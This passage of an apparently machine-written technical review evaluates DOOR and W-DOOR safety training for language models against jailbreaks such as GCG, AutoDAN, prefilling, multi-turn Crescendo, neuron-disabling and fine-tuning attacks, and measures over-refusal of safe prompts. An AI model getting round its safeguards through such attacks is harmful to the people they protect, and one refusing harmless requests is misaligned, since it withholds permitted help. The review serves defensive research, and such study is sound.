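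The unlearning term makes a larger difference against GCG. DOOR's ASR is five points below SFT's on both models, or about 20 fewer successes if the evaluation used all 400 HarmBench behaviours. On Gemma, prefix-augmented SFT achieved a smaller reduction than this, from 19.0 to 15.6 percent. DOOR's improvement over SFT is less consistent against AutoDAN, at 4.1 points on Llama and half a point on Gemma.

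DPO roughly matches SFT against both suffix attacks on Llama, though it is three times as vulnerable to prefilling. Plausibly, lowering the probability of harmful answers helps against suffix attacks, while training the model to refuse partway through an answer helps against prefilling. DOOR does both, which would help it against both kinds of attack.

All of the suffix results are seriously limited because the team optimised the GCG and AutoDAN texts against the original model and reused them against every defended one. Someone attacking an open-weight model would optimise against that model directly. The reported rates measure how well old attacks transfer to a new defence, and an adapted attack would probably succeed more often. Outside researchers can run such an attack on the W-DOOR version of Llama, which is available with the dataset in wicai24's collection *DOOR* on the model-sharing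 site Hugging Face. The collection has no DOOR or DPO model for comparison.

### Circuit breakers and TAR

Circuit breakers work on the vectors inside the model instead of the words it produces. Let $h_{\text{orig}}(x)$ be a vector that the original model computes at a chosen layer while processing a harmful text $x$, and $h_\theta(x)$ the corresponding vector in the model under training. Zou and colleagues minimise

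$$\max\big(0,\ \cos(h_{\text{orig}}(x),\, h_\theta(x))\big)$$

The cosine is 1 when the vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles, so training stops once the new vector is at right angles to the old one. This is meant to stop a model that has started a harmful answer from continuing it coherently. A second term penalises the distance $\lVert h_{\text{orig}}(x') - h_\theta(x')\rVert_2$ on harmless text $x'$. Its weight starts at zero and rises until the two terms have equal weight.

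The circuit-breaker model beats W-DOOR on three of the four attacks. Part of its advantage comes from the data. Zhao and colleagues point out that it trained on examples in the style of HarmBench, the source of the GCG and AutoDAN tests, and that its retain set included XSTest. Neither fact explains its multi-turn result. It gave harmful answers in only 21.3 percent of the multi-turn conversations, compared with 44.7 percent for W-DOOR, even though those conversations come from SORRY-Bench, which supplied nearly half of DOOR's training requests. This result is more impressive because Zou and colleagues had concentrated on single-turn conversations.

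On prefilling the ranking reverses, with an ASR of 33.8 percent for circuit breakers and 3.4 percent for W-DOOR. In Zou and colleagues' own prefilling test, circuit breakers did much better, cutting the ASR on Llama-3-8B-Instruct from 84.9 to 3.3 percent. The two teams used different requests, openings and judges, any of which could have caused the discrepancy. The choice of requests is a good candidate, because each defence did best on the material closest to its own training data. When Zou and colleagues trained separate circuit breakers for six categories of harm, robustness in a test category depended largely on how close the training data was to it. Their prefilling test used HarmBench, while the DOOR team's used SORRY-Bench, and the DOOR training data included four requests from each of SORRY-Bench's 45 categories.

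Adapted attacks also matter when evaluating circuit breakers. In *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers*, Schwinn (2024) modified one kind of attack and concluded that some of the method's robustness claims may be overestimated.

The comparison with TAR is much less useful, because TAR is a defence against fine-tuning and the version tested is specific to biology. A general jailbreak test is not a fair measure of it. In that test, TAR barely changes the success rates of prefilling and multi-turn attacks, and it raises AutoDAN's from 19.8 percent on the original model to 57.8 percent.

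### Multi-turn attacks

DOOR adds little protection in longer conversations. The team generated these with Crescendo, an automated method that turns one harmful request into a dialogue of up to ten turns. The original model wrote all the intermediate replies, and the judge assessed only each defended model's final answer. The defended models therefore could not refuse earlier in the conversation, which may understate their safety. But the attacker also could not adapt to their replies, which may overstate it.

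The Llama set has 94 conversations. Converted into counts, the results are 49 harmful answers each for the original model and DPO, 48 for SFT, 46 for DOOR and 42 for W-DOOR. Chance could explain the gap of seven between the original model and W-DOOR unless almost every changed verdict went in W-DOOR's favour, and readers can't tell from the published totals whether that happened.

W-DOOR's advantage is more convincing on Gemma. The published rates all correspond to whole numbers out of 101 conversations, although the team's breakdown by length adds up to only 68. If the total is 101, the original model gave 56 harmful answers and W-DOOR gave 35. Plain DOOR gave 53, more than the 45 from DPO, the method it is supposed to improve on. The difference between DOOR and DPO is also small enough to be noise, but it does not support the claim that DOOR is generally more robust than DPO.

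The selection of conversations adds another uncertainty. Zhao and colleagues kept only dialogues in which Crescendo had judged the original model's behaviour harmful by the end. Yet the original model's ASR on those dialogues was only 52.1 percent for Llama and 55.4 percent for Gemma. Either the second judge was stricter, the model's final answers changed between runs, or both. This discrepancy is larger than any difference between the defences. Zhao and colleagues also started from 180 SORRY-Bench requests, the same number as in the training data, and do not make clear whether the two sets overlap.

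They also report that W-DOOR becomes more robust as conversations get longer, while the other methods generally get worse. They suggest that its token weights encourage refusals after longer harmful passages. Only 12 of the Llama conversations have seven or more turns, and just one has ten, so the trend is based on very few long conversations.

### Does prefilling predict the other attacks?

Zhao and colleagues consider the prefilling ASR a reliable measure of overall robustness and use it as the only safety measure when comparing checkpoints during training. The rankings of the four Llama models they trained themselves mostly agree across attacks. W-DOOR is best or tied for best on every attack, with DOOR next.

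Circuit breakers are a large exception, since they rank fifth among the six defences on prefilling but first on the other three attacks. Gemma is another, since the three methods behind W-DOOR rank DOOR, SFT, DPO on prefilling and in the reverse order on multi-turn attacks. Prefilling may be a convenient way to compare versions of one method trained on similar data, but it is a poor substitute for the other tests when the defences work differently.

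### The cost to ability and harmless requests

On Llama, none of the four new models loses more than 1.3 points on HellaSwag, and DOOR and DPO differ by only 0.1. The losses are larger on Gemma, at 5.8 points for DPO, 3.2 for DOOR, 2.9 for W-DOOR and 2.3 for SFT. Zhao and colleagues credit W-DOOR with preserving ability best, which is true of their Llama models but not of Gemma. In partial experiments with plain gradient ascent, accuracy fell sharply on HellaSwag and on MMLU, a test of knowledge across many subjects, as one would expect from the argument for NPO.

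Most of the gain in robustness came in the first epoch, usually along with a drop in ability that later training reversed. DPO lost more ability than the SFT-based methods when training continued. Developers could therefore stop a run early without losing much safety, though for W-DOOR the later epochs did no significant damage.

The XSTest column is harder to interpret. Röttger and colleagues wrote 250 safe prompts that resemble unsafe ones, such as a question about how to kill a Python process, and 200 unsafe prompts for contrast. The DOOR paper reports refusal rates on "350 safe queries" from XSTest, but the test has only 250. The rates suggest that the experiments used all 450 prompts, safe and unsafe. After rounding, all twelve rates equal a whole number of refusals out of 450, while six are impossible with 250 prompts and eight are impossible with 350.

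So the published rates very probably mix safe and unsafe prompts. This would also explain why they are so high. Röttger and colleagues considered Llama 2 badly over-cautious because it fully refused 38 percent of the safe prompts, and it would be odd if the original Llama 3 and Gemma models both refused more.

If the rates do cover all 450 prompts, a perfect model would refuse the 200 unsafe ones and answer the rest, scoring 44.4 percent, so a lower rate isn't necessarily better. W-DOOR's 44.0 percent is 198 refusals, which could all be of unsafe prompts or could include dozens of safe ones. The original Llama's 184 refusals are just as ambiguous. DPO's 205 refusals on Llama must include at least five safe prompts, but could include more.

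Zhao and colleagues state in their lay summary for the conference that their training does not cause a model to refuse safe requests too often. That may be true, but these figures cannot establish it. Their finding that over-refusal decreases during training has the same problem, because the measured rate would also fall if the model answered more of the unsafe prompts.

The authors are more cautious about W-DOOR in the paper itself and suggest why it might refuse too much. Training cuts harmful answers at a random point, so some prefixes end before anything harmful appears. The model may then learn to switch to a refusal after a harmless opening. The concern is reasonable, and testing it would require counting refusals on safe prompts separately.

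### Other ways to weight the tokens

W-DOOR's weights depend on a temperature $\tau$, and the team tried values from 2 to 10 on Gemma. They also tested a version that compares the DPO model with a deliberately jailbroken one instead of the reference model, and another that replaces the exponential formula with

$$\omega_t = \sigma\!\left(\gamma \log \frac{\pi_{\text{DPO}}(y^s_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^s_t)}\right)$$

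where the probabilities depend on the preceding text as before. A token with the same probability in both models gets a weight of one half. With $\gamma = 1$ the weights change gradually around that value, and with $\gamma = 100$ they behave almost like a switch, near 1 for tokens that DPO made more likely and near 0 for those it made less likely.

Zhao and colleagues conclude that robustness does not depend much on which variant is used. Across these variants and the different prefix lengths, prefilling ASR stayed between roughly 3 and 8 percent on Llama and below 3 percent on Gemma. These rates are all low, but the Llama range is wider than the 2.1-point gap between DOOR and W-DOOR.

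If such different weights give similar results, their exact values probably matter little. The paper does not report a more useful experiment, which would keep W-DOOR's token-by-token unlearning but give every refusal token the same weight. This would separate the effects of the two changes that W-DOOR makes at once.

The paper shows examples of the weights. After a harmful prefix, words such as "cannot" receive high values, with some noise. Without a prefix, most of the weight falls on words that have little to do with refusing. This suggests that the team calculated the weights with the prefix in place, even though the printed formula leaves it out, which eases the worry that the weights ignore the harmful context.

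### Measurements inside the models

Zhao and colleagues tested how far into an answer training changed each model's predictions. At each of the first 20 positions, they measured the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the trained model's next-token predictions and the original model's. This measure is zero when the predictions are identical and grows as they differ more. DPO and NPO mostly changed predictions for the first few tokens. SFT, DOOR and W-DOOR, all with prefix augmentation, produced larger changes that extended more evenly into the answer, and W-DOOR produced the largest.

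DOOR also reports the average log-probability of refusal tokens placed after a harmful prefix, as in a prefilling attack, over the first 100 positions. Training with DPO made these tokens less likely than they were under the original model. This is the best evidence in the paper that the problem affects safety training with clearly different answers, and not only the near-identical pairs in which Razin and colleagues found it.

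W-DOOR also reduced the probability of harmful tokens late in an answer much more than DOOR did. Zhao and colleagues think this is because W-DOOR puts less weight on unimportant refusal words that also occur in harmful answers, so refusal training interferes less with unlearning. A simpler explanation is that W-DOOR unlearns token by token, and this unlearning fades much more slowly than DOOR's.

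Finally, the team plotted activations from Gemma's 16th layer using t-SNE, which arranges high-dimensional vectors on a plane so that close neighbours stay close. Safe and harmful answers formed more clearly separated groups in W-DOOR than in the original model, while the DPO plot looked much like the original. Distances between groups in a t-SNE plot are unreliable, so these results are suggestive at most.

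All three measurements use the training data, and the models that changed most on it were also the most robust to prefilling. Zhao and colleagues infer that a model must move further from its starting point to become more robust. But this is only a correlation across a few models, and the most robust ones share the same prefix-augmented SFT term, which could independently cause both the larger changes and the better refusals.

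## Tests by other researchers, and the question of fine-tuning attacks

Two groups tested these losses in late 2026, each as a baseline for a new method. Such comparisons tend to favour the new method because its inventors usually tune it more carefully than the baselines. The results are still useful because both groups used attacks that Zhao and colleagues had not tried. Neither group tested prefilling, the attack that DOOR and W-DOOR had resisted best.

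### Reworded requests and attacks on the model's internals

Dashtbani and Dmitrienko (2026), in *Addition by Subtraction*, trained W-DOOR on Gemma-2-2B with the settings from the DOOR paper. They attacked it with 440 harmful SORRY-Bench requests in ten rewritten forms, including slang, misspelled text, role play and appeals to expert authority. The average ASR fell only from 41.58 percent for the original model to 35.36 percent.

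That is a weak result on requests so close to the training data. W-DOOR's published training set contains 180 SORRY-Bench requests, about 40 percent of the benchmark. If Dashtbani and Dmitrienko used that set, many of the test items were rewordings of requests that W-DOOR had already learned to refuse. One likely reason for the weak result is that training on harmful prefixes prepares a model to stop a harmful answer it has already begun, whereas a reworded request requires it to recognise the harm before it writes anything.

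Over-refusal rose from 2 to 9 percent on 100 safe XSTest prompts. Seven extra refusals are not many, but they support the DOOR team's suspicion that W-DOOR may refuse too much, and the DOOR paper has no separate count of refusals on safe prompts. Accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of general ability, rose from 60.25 to 64.94 percent.

Dashtbani and Dmitrienko focused mainly on attackers who have the model's weights and interfere with its internal workings. Two of their three attacks disable neurons that refusals depend on, and the third suppresses an internal signal associated with refusing. A judge scored the answers to 313 harmful requests from 0, for a refusal or a useless reply, to 1, for a specific and convincing harmful answer. W-DOOR lowered the average score from 0.71 to 0.62 under one neuron attack, from 0.50 to 0.19 under the other, and from 0.80 to 0.55 under the signal-suppressing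 attack.

Their own method disables the important neurons step by step during DPO training, so the model has to learn to refuse without them, and restores them at the end. It scored 0.23, 0.05 and 0.08. The 0.23 comes from an attack that the two authors had developed with a colleague. They also use this attack to select the neurons for their training, which gives their method an advantage, so the other two attacks are fairer tests.

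A plain DPO run, without disabled neurons, scored 0.52 on that attack, better than W-DOOR's 0.62. This is weak evidence about the two loss functions because the training setups differed. The DPO model trained on 1,000 safety pairs from a different dataset with $\beta$ at 0.1, while W-DOOR in its original form used 400 pairs and a $\beta$ of 0.5. Dashtbani and Dmitrienko also describe adding 150 safe XSTest prompts to their training data, though their detailed settings mention this only for two Llama models. If the Gemma runs included them, training on similar prompts may partly explain the over-refusal rates of 4 percent for their method and 7 percent for DPO.

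### Multi-turn attacks with matched training data

Li, Li and colleagues (2026) compare the losses more closely in *TRACE*. They trained every method on the same 400 requests, refusals and harmful answers, taken from the two benchmarks that DOOR used, and used the published settings for DOOR and W-DOOR.

Li and colleagues' multi-turn tests are harder than the one in the DOOR paper. Five of the seven attacks adapt to the target model's replies, and the other two replay fixed conversations. An attack counts as successful if any reply is harmful, whereas Zhao and colleagues judged only the last reply. For GCG, Li and colleagues reused the attack texts that the DOOR team released. The table gives attack success rates in percent for the three models that they trained in full, with the seven multi-turn results averaged.

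| Method | Gemma-3-1B, multi-turn | Llama-3.1-8B, multi-turn | Qwen-3.5-9B, multi-turn | Gemma-3-1B, GCG | Llama-3.1-8B, GCG | Qwen-3.5-9B, GCG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 62.3 | 59.9 | 56.4 | 18.0 | 18.6 | 7.0 |
| SFT | 58.7 | 60.3 | 53.7 | 17.3 | 25.9 | 5.1 |
| DPO | 59.0 | 58.9 | 55.0 | 15.8 | 15.4 | 14.5 |
| DOOR | 59.7 | 61.3 | 54.1 | 11.3 | 23.9 | 5.3 |
| W-DOOR | 53.1 | 59.3 | 49.9 | 12.8 | 25.9 | 3.5 |
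| TRACE | 26.5 | 27.1 | 27.3 | 0.1 | 3.3 | 0.0 |

Plain DOOR does no better than DPO in conversations. W-DOOR beats DPO by five to six points on Gemma and Qwen but not on Llama. The DOOR paper's own results on Gemma-2 also put W-DOOR ahead of DPO and DPO ahead of DOOR.

The GCG results give less support to the original findings. Zhao and colleagues had measured a five-point advantage for DOOR over SFT on both of their models. Here the advantage is six points on Gemma, two on Llama and zero on Qwen. Compared with the untrained Llama, GCG worked better against the versions trained with DOOR and W-DOOR, and worse against the one trained with DPO.

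Some of the published numbers must be wrong, however. The entries for the original Llama-3.1-8B and the original Qwen-3.5-27B are identical to two decimal places on all seven multi-turn attacks. W-DOOR's entries for Llama also match those for Qwen-3.6-27B on six of the seven. Somebody probably copied rows by mistake, and readers can't tell which model the figures belong to. The Gemma and Qwen-3.5-9B rows have no such matches and are more trustworthy.

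It is also unclear whether Li and colleagues trained their DOOR baseline with harmful prefixes. They write that their training examples contained no added prefix, and they describe the baseline as refusal training on the safe answers plus NPO on the harmful ones. The code could have added prefixes during training, but they do not mention it. Without prefixes, the comparison would omit the part of DOOR that contributed most to its resistance to prefilling.

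For the two 27-billion-parameter models, Li and colleagues used LoRA, which trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights frozen. In those runs, W-DOOR's code gave every token the same weight and dropped the retain loss, so they do not test the full method. This reduced version still averaged 42.8 percent on Qwen-3.5-27B's multi-turn attacks, compared with 50.0 for DOOR and 55.6 for DPO. Equal token weights evidently did not prevent a good result, though dropping the retain loss may have helped, since it no longer competed with the safety terms.

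TRACE's own token weights offer another hint. Let $a_t$ be the log-probability of a refusal token in the reference model minus its log-probability in a copy that no longer refuses. W-DOOR would base the token's weight on a ratio of this kind for that token alone. TRACE also counts the tokens that follow:

$$G_t = a_t + d\,G_{t+1}$$

Suppose a refusal ends with "I cannot", $a_t$ is 2 for "I" and 3 for "cannot", and the discount $d$ is 0.5. Then $G_t$ is 3.5 for "I" and 3 for "cannot", so the word that leads to the refusal gets more credit than the refusal word.

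The average multi-turn ASR on Llama was 43.6 percent with $d = 0$, which ignores later tokens, and 27.1 percent with $d = 0.5$. It was 42.1 percent when Li and colleagues set every $a_t$ to zero. Looking at each token alone was therefore no better than having no information about refusals. The comparison is only suggestive, because setting the scores to zero also disrupted the normalisation of the weights, and Li and colleagues chose their settings on the test benchmarks. But it fits the DOOR team's finding that the exact token weights made little difference.

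The two evaluations agree on side effects. After W-DOOR training, Llama-3.1-8B refused 11.75 percent of safe XSTest prompts, compared with 5.48 percent for the original model. The rate was 5.41 percent with DOOR, 10.16 percent with DPO, and 17.23 percent with TRACE. None of the three older methods lowered MMLU or HellaSwag scores by more than 1.2 points on any of the three smaller models. DPO lowered them by at most 0.6 points, so the damage to ability that Zhao and colleagues saw on Gemma-2 did not recur.

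### No fine-tuning attack on a DOOR model

The DOOR paper reports no fine-tuning attack on a model trained with DOOR or W-DOOR. It uses fine-tuning only to produce the copy that writes harmful answers, and it tests TAR, a defence against fine-tuning, only with attacks through the input. Creating the copy took just 110 examples, which shows how vulnerable the original models were to fine-tuning. Repeating that step on the finished DOOR model would have been an easy first test.

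The later evaluations don't test fine-tuning attacks either. Dashtbani and Dmitrienko exclude fine-tuning from the attacks they consider, and Li and colleagues attack only through prompts and conversations. Li and colleagues cite *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, by Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025), as evidence that safeguards added late in training often fail to last once developers release the weights.

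The closest measurements are in *RefusalGuard* (Asif and Amiri, 2026), which used LoRA to fine-tune safety-trained models on only ten harmful examples. Across three benchmarks, the ASR after fine-tuning was 67.5 to 74 percent for Gemma-2-9B and 69 to 75 percent for Llama-3.1-8B. As the Llama model's internal responses to harmful requests moved steadily away from the directions associated with refusal during training, its ASR rose.

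Their remedy penalises that movement. If $h$ is an internal vector before the adaptation, $\tilde h$ the same vector afterwards, and $P$ the projection onto the refusal directions, the training loss becomes

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{task}} + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}\,\lVert P(\tilde h - h)\rVert_2^2$$

With this penalty, the ASR stayed at or below 3 percent. The protection works only if whoever runs the fine-tuning applies the penalty. A company that fine-tunes models for its customers can do this, but an attacker who has downloaded the weights can leave it out.

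Asif and Amiri did not test a DOOR model, and the theory gives no clear prediction for one. Unlearning lowers the probability of harmful tokens, so an attacker has to raise it further. But ordinary fine-tuning pushes a token's score up with strength $1-\pi$, where $\pi$ is the token's current probability. This strength is 0.4 for a token with probability 0.6 and almost 1 for a token with probability one in a million, so the attack pushes hardest on the tokens that unlearning has suppressed most. Prefix augmentation made Qi and colleagues' model slightly more resistant, and it might do the same for DOOR. Only an experiment could show whether the unlearning term adds any resistance.

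### Whether NPO removes knowledge

Zhao and colleagues present NPO as a way to remove harmful knowledge that refusal training leaves in place. Their evidence is that the model became less likely to write the harmful answers in the training data. This measures the probability of particular texts in a particular context, not what the model could write in another context.

In DOOR, a single token can account for the whole drop in an answer's probability, as in Qi and colleagues' example of a blocked first token. If that token becomes a million times less likely, so does the whole answer. With $\beta = 0.5$, NPO's weight $w$ then falls to 0.002, and unlearning practically stops before the rest of the answer has been unlearned.

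W-DOOR avoids this problem by treating each token separately, but Li and colleagues point out that suppressing one token can leave likely alternatives available. Suppose a model continues a soup recipe with "chop" at a probability of 0.6 and "dice" at 0.3. If training removes "chop" and the other probabilities keep their proportions, "dice" rises to 0.75, so the model will probably still give nearly the same instruction.

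The attack results also suggest that harmful knowledge remains in the model after DOOR training. DOOR models gave harmful answers in 54 to 61 percent of Li and colleagues' multi-turn attacks, which they could not have done without the relevant knowledge. Dashtbani and Dmitrienko's score of 0.62 for W-DOOR is stronger evidence, because their attack disables neurons, which adds no information to the model. The information in those answers must already have been in the weights, although the judge scored how specific and convincing the answers were and did not check every fact.

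Neither result rules out that DOOR erased some knowledge about the 400 requests in its training set, since the attacks mostly covered other requests. A relearning test would examine this directly by retraining the model on part of the unlearned material and checking whether it recovers the rest. If it did so faster than a model that never had the knowledge, that would mean unlearning had only hidden it. Neither Zhao and colleagues nor the two later groups ran such a test.

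### Repairing DPO instead of splitting it

Other researchers have kept DPO's single comparison and adjusted it. Balanced DPO (B-DPO), from Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Safety Alignment via Balanced Direct Preference Optimization*, starts from a different diagnosis. For each answer it measures the mutual information $I$ with the request, meaning how much the request reduces the model's uncertainty as it predicts the answer. If the values for the two answers differ widely, they argue, the model overfits one answer and misses the general preference. B-DPO therefore gives the better-understood answer a smaller weight:

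$$\lambda_s = \frac{2\,I(x,y^h)^{\alpha}}{I(x,y^s)^{\alpha}+I(x,y^h)^{\alpha}}, \qquad \lambda_h = 2-\lambda_s$$

Here $\alpha$ is 1.5 and has nothing to do with DOOR's $\alpha$. If the refusal has twice the mutual information of the harmful answer, $\lambda_s$ is 0.52 and $\lambda_h$ is 1.48. The update direction, with the same fading weight $v$ as in DPO, is

$$\beta v\,\big[\lambda_s \nabla\log\pi_\theta(y^s \mid x) - \lambda_h \nabla\log\pi_\theta(y^h \mid x)\big]$$

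On unsafe requests, the safe answer tended to have the higher mutual information. B-DPO therefore puts less weight on making the refusal more likely and more on making the harmful answer less likely, which is nearly the opposite of what DOOR recommends. It also keeps the fading updates that DOOR criticises, because a scaling factor deliberately holds the overall update strength at DPO's level.

B-DPO improved on DPO in its inventors' tests, which used 20,000 preference pairs. On a set of plain harmful requests, Qwen-2-7B answered safely 92.0 percent of the time after B-DPO and 84.0 percent after DPO. The gain on Mistral-7B was smaller, from 70.3 percent with DPO to 73.5 percent with B-DPO. The B-DPO paper cites DOOR but does not test it.

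Li and colleagues tested both DOOR and B-DPO and found almost no difference between them. B-DPO's average multi-turn ASR was 58.9 percent on Gemma, 61.1 on Llama and 54.3 on Qwen-3.5-9B, within a point of DOOR's on each model. W-DOOR did better than B-DPO on all three. This comparison is also shaky, because B-DPO's GCG result is exactly 15.70 percent on all three models, which suggests more copied entries.

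*SafeDPO* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) trains on answers that people have ranked for helpfulness and separately labelled safe or unsafe. According to *BSO* (2026), the method reverses the ranking when the preferred answer is unsafe and the other is safe, then adds a safety margin to the DPO loss for pairs with one safe and one unsafe answer. Kim and colleagues prove, under mild assumptions, that their objective has the same best solution as safety-constrained training with separate reward and cost models. *BSO*, which proposes a rival method, calls the margin a heuristic. Both claims can be true, because an added margin may leave the best solution unchanged even if it doesn't follow from the derivation.

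On DOOR's data the swap would change nothing, because the refusal is always the preferred answer. The margin would apply to every pair. If it raises the gap that DPO must reach by an amount $M$, the fading weight becomes

$$v = \frac{1}{1+e^{m-M}}$$

In the earlier example of a refusal that had lost probability, $m$ was 5 and $v$ was 0.0067. A margin of 2 would raise $v$ to 0.047, about seven times its earlier value. DPO would then keep updating the model for longer, but the refusal could still become less likely. In the B-DPO paper's tests, SafeDPO did better than DPO on plain harmful requests for all three models, but worse against GCG on each. Li and colleagues did not include SafeDPO in their baselines, so their results do not show how it compares with DOOR.
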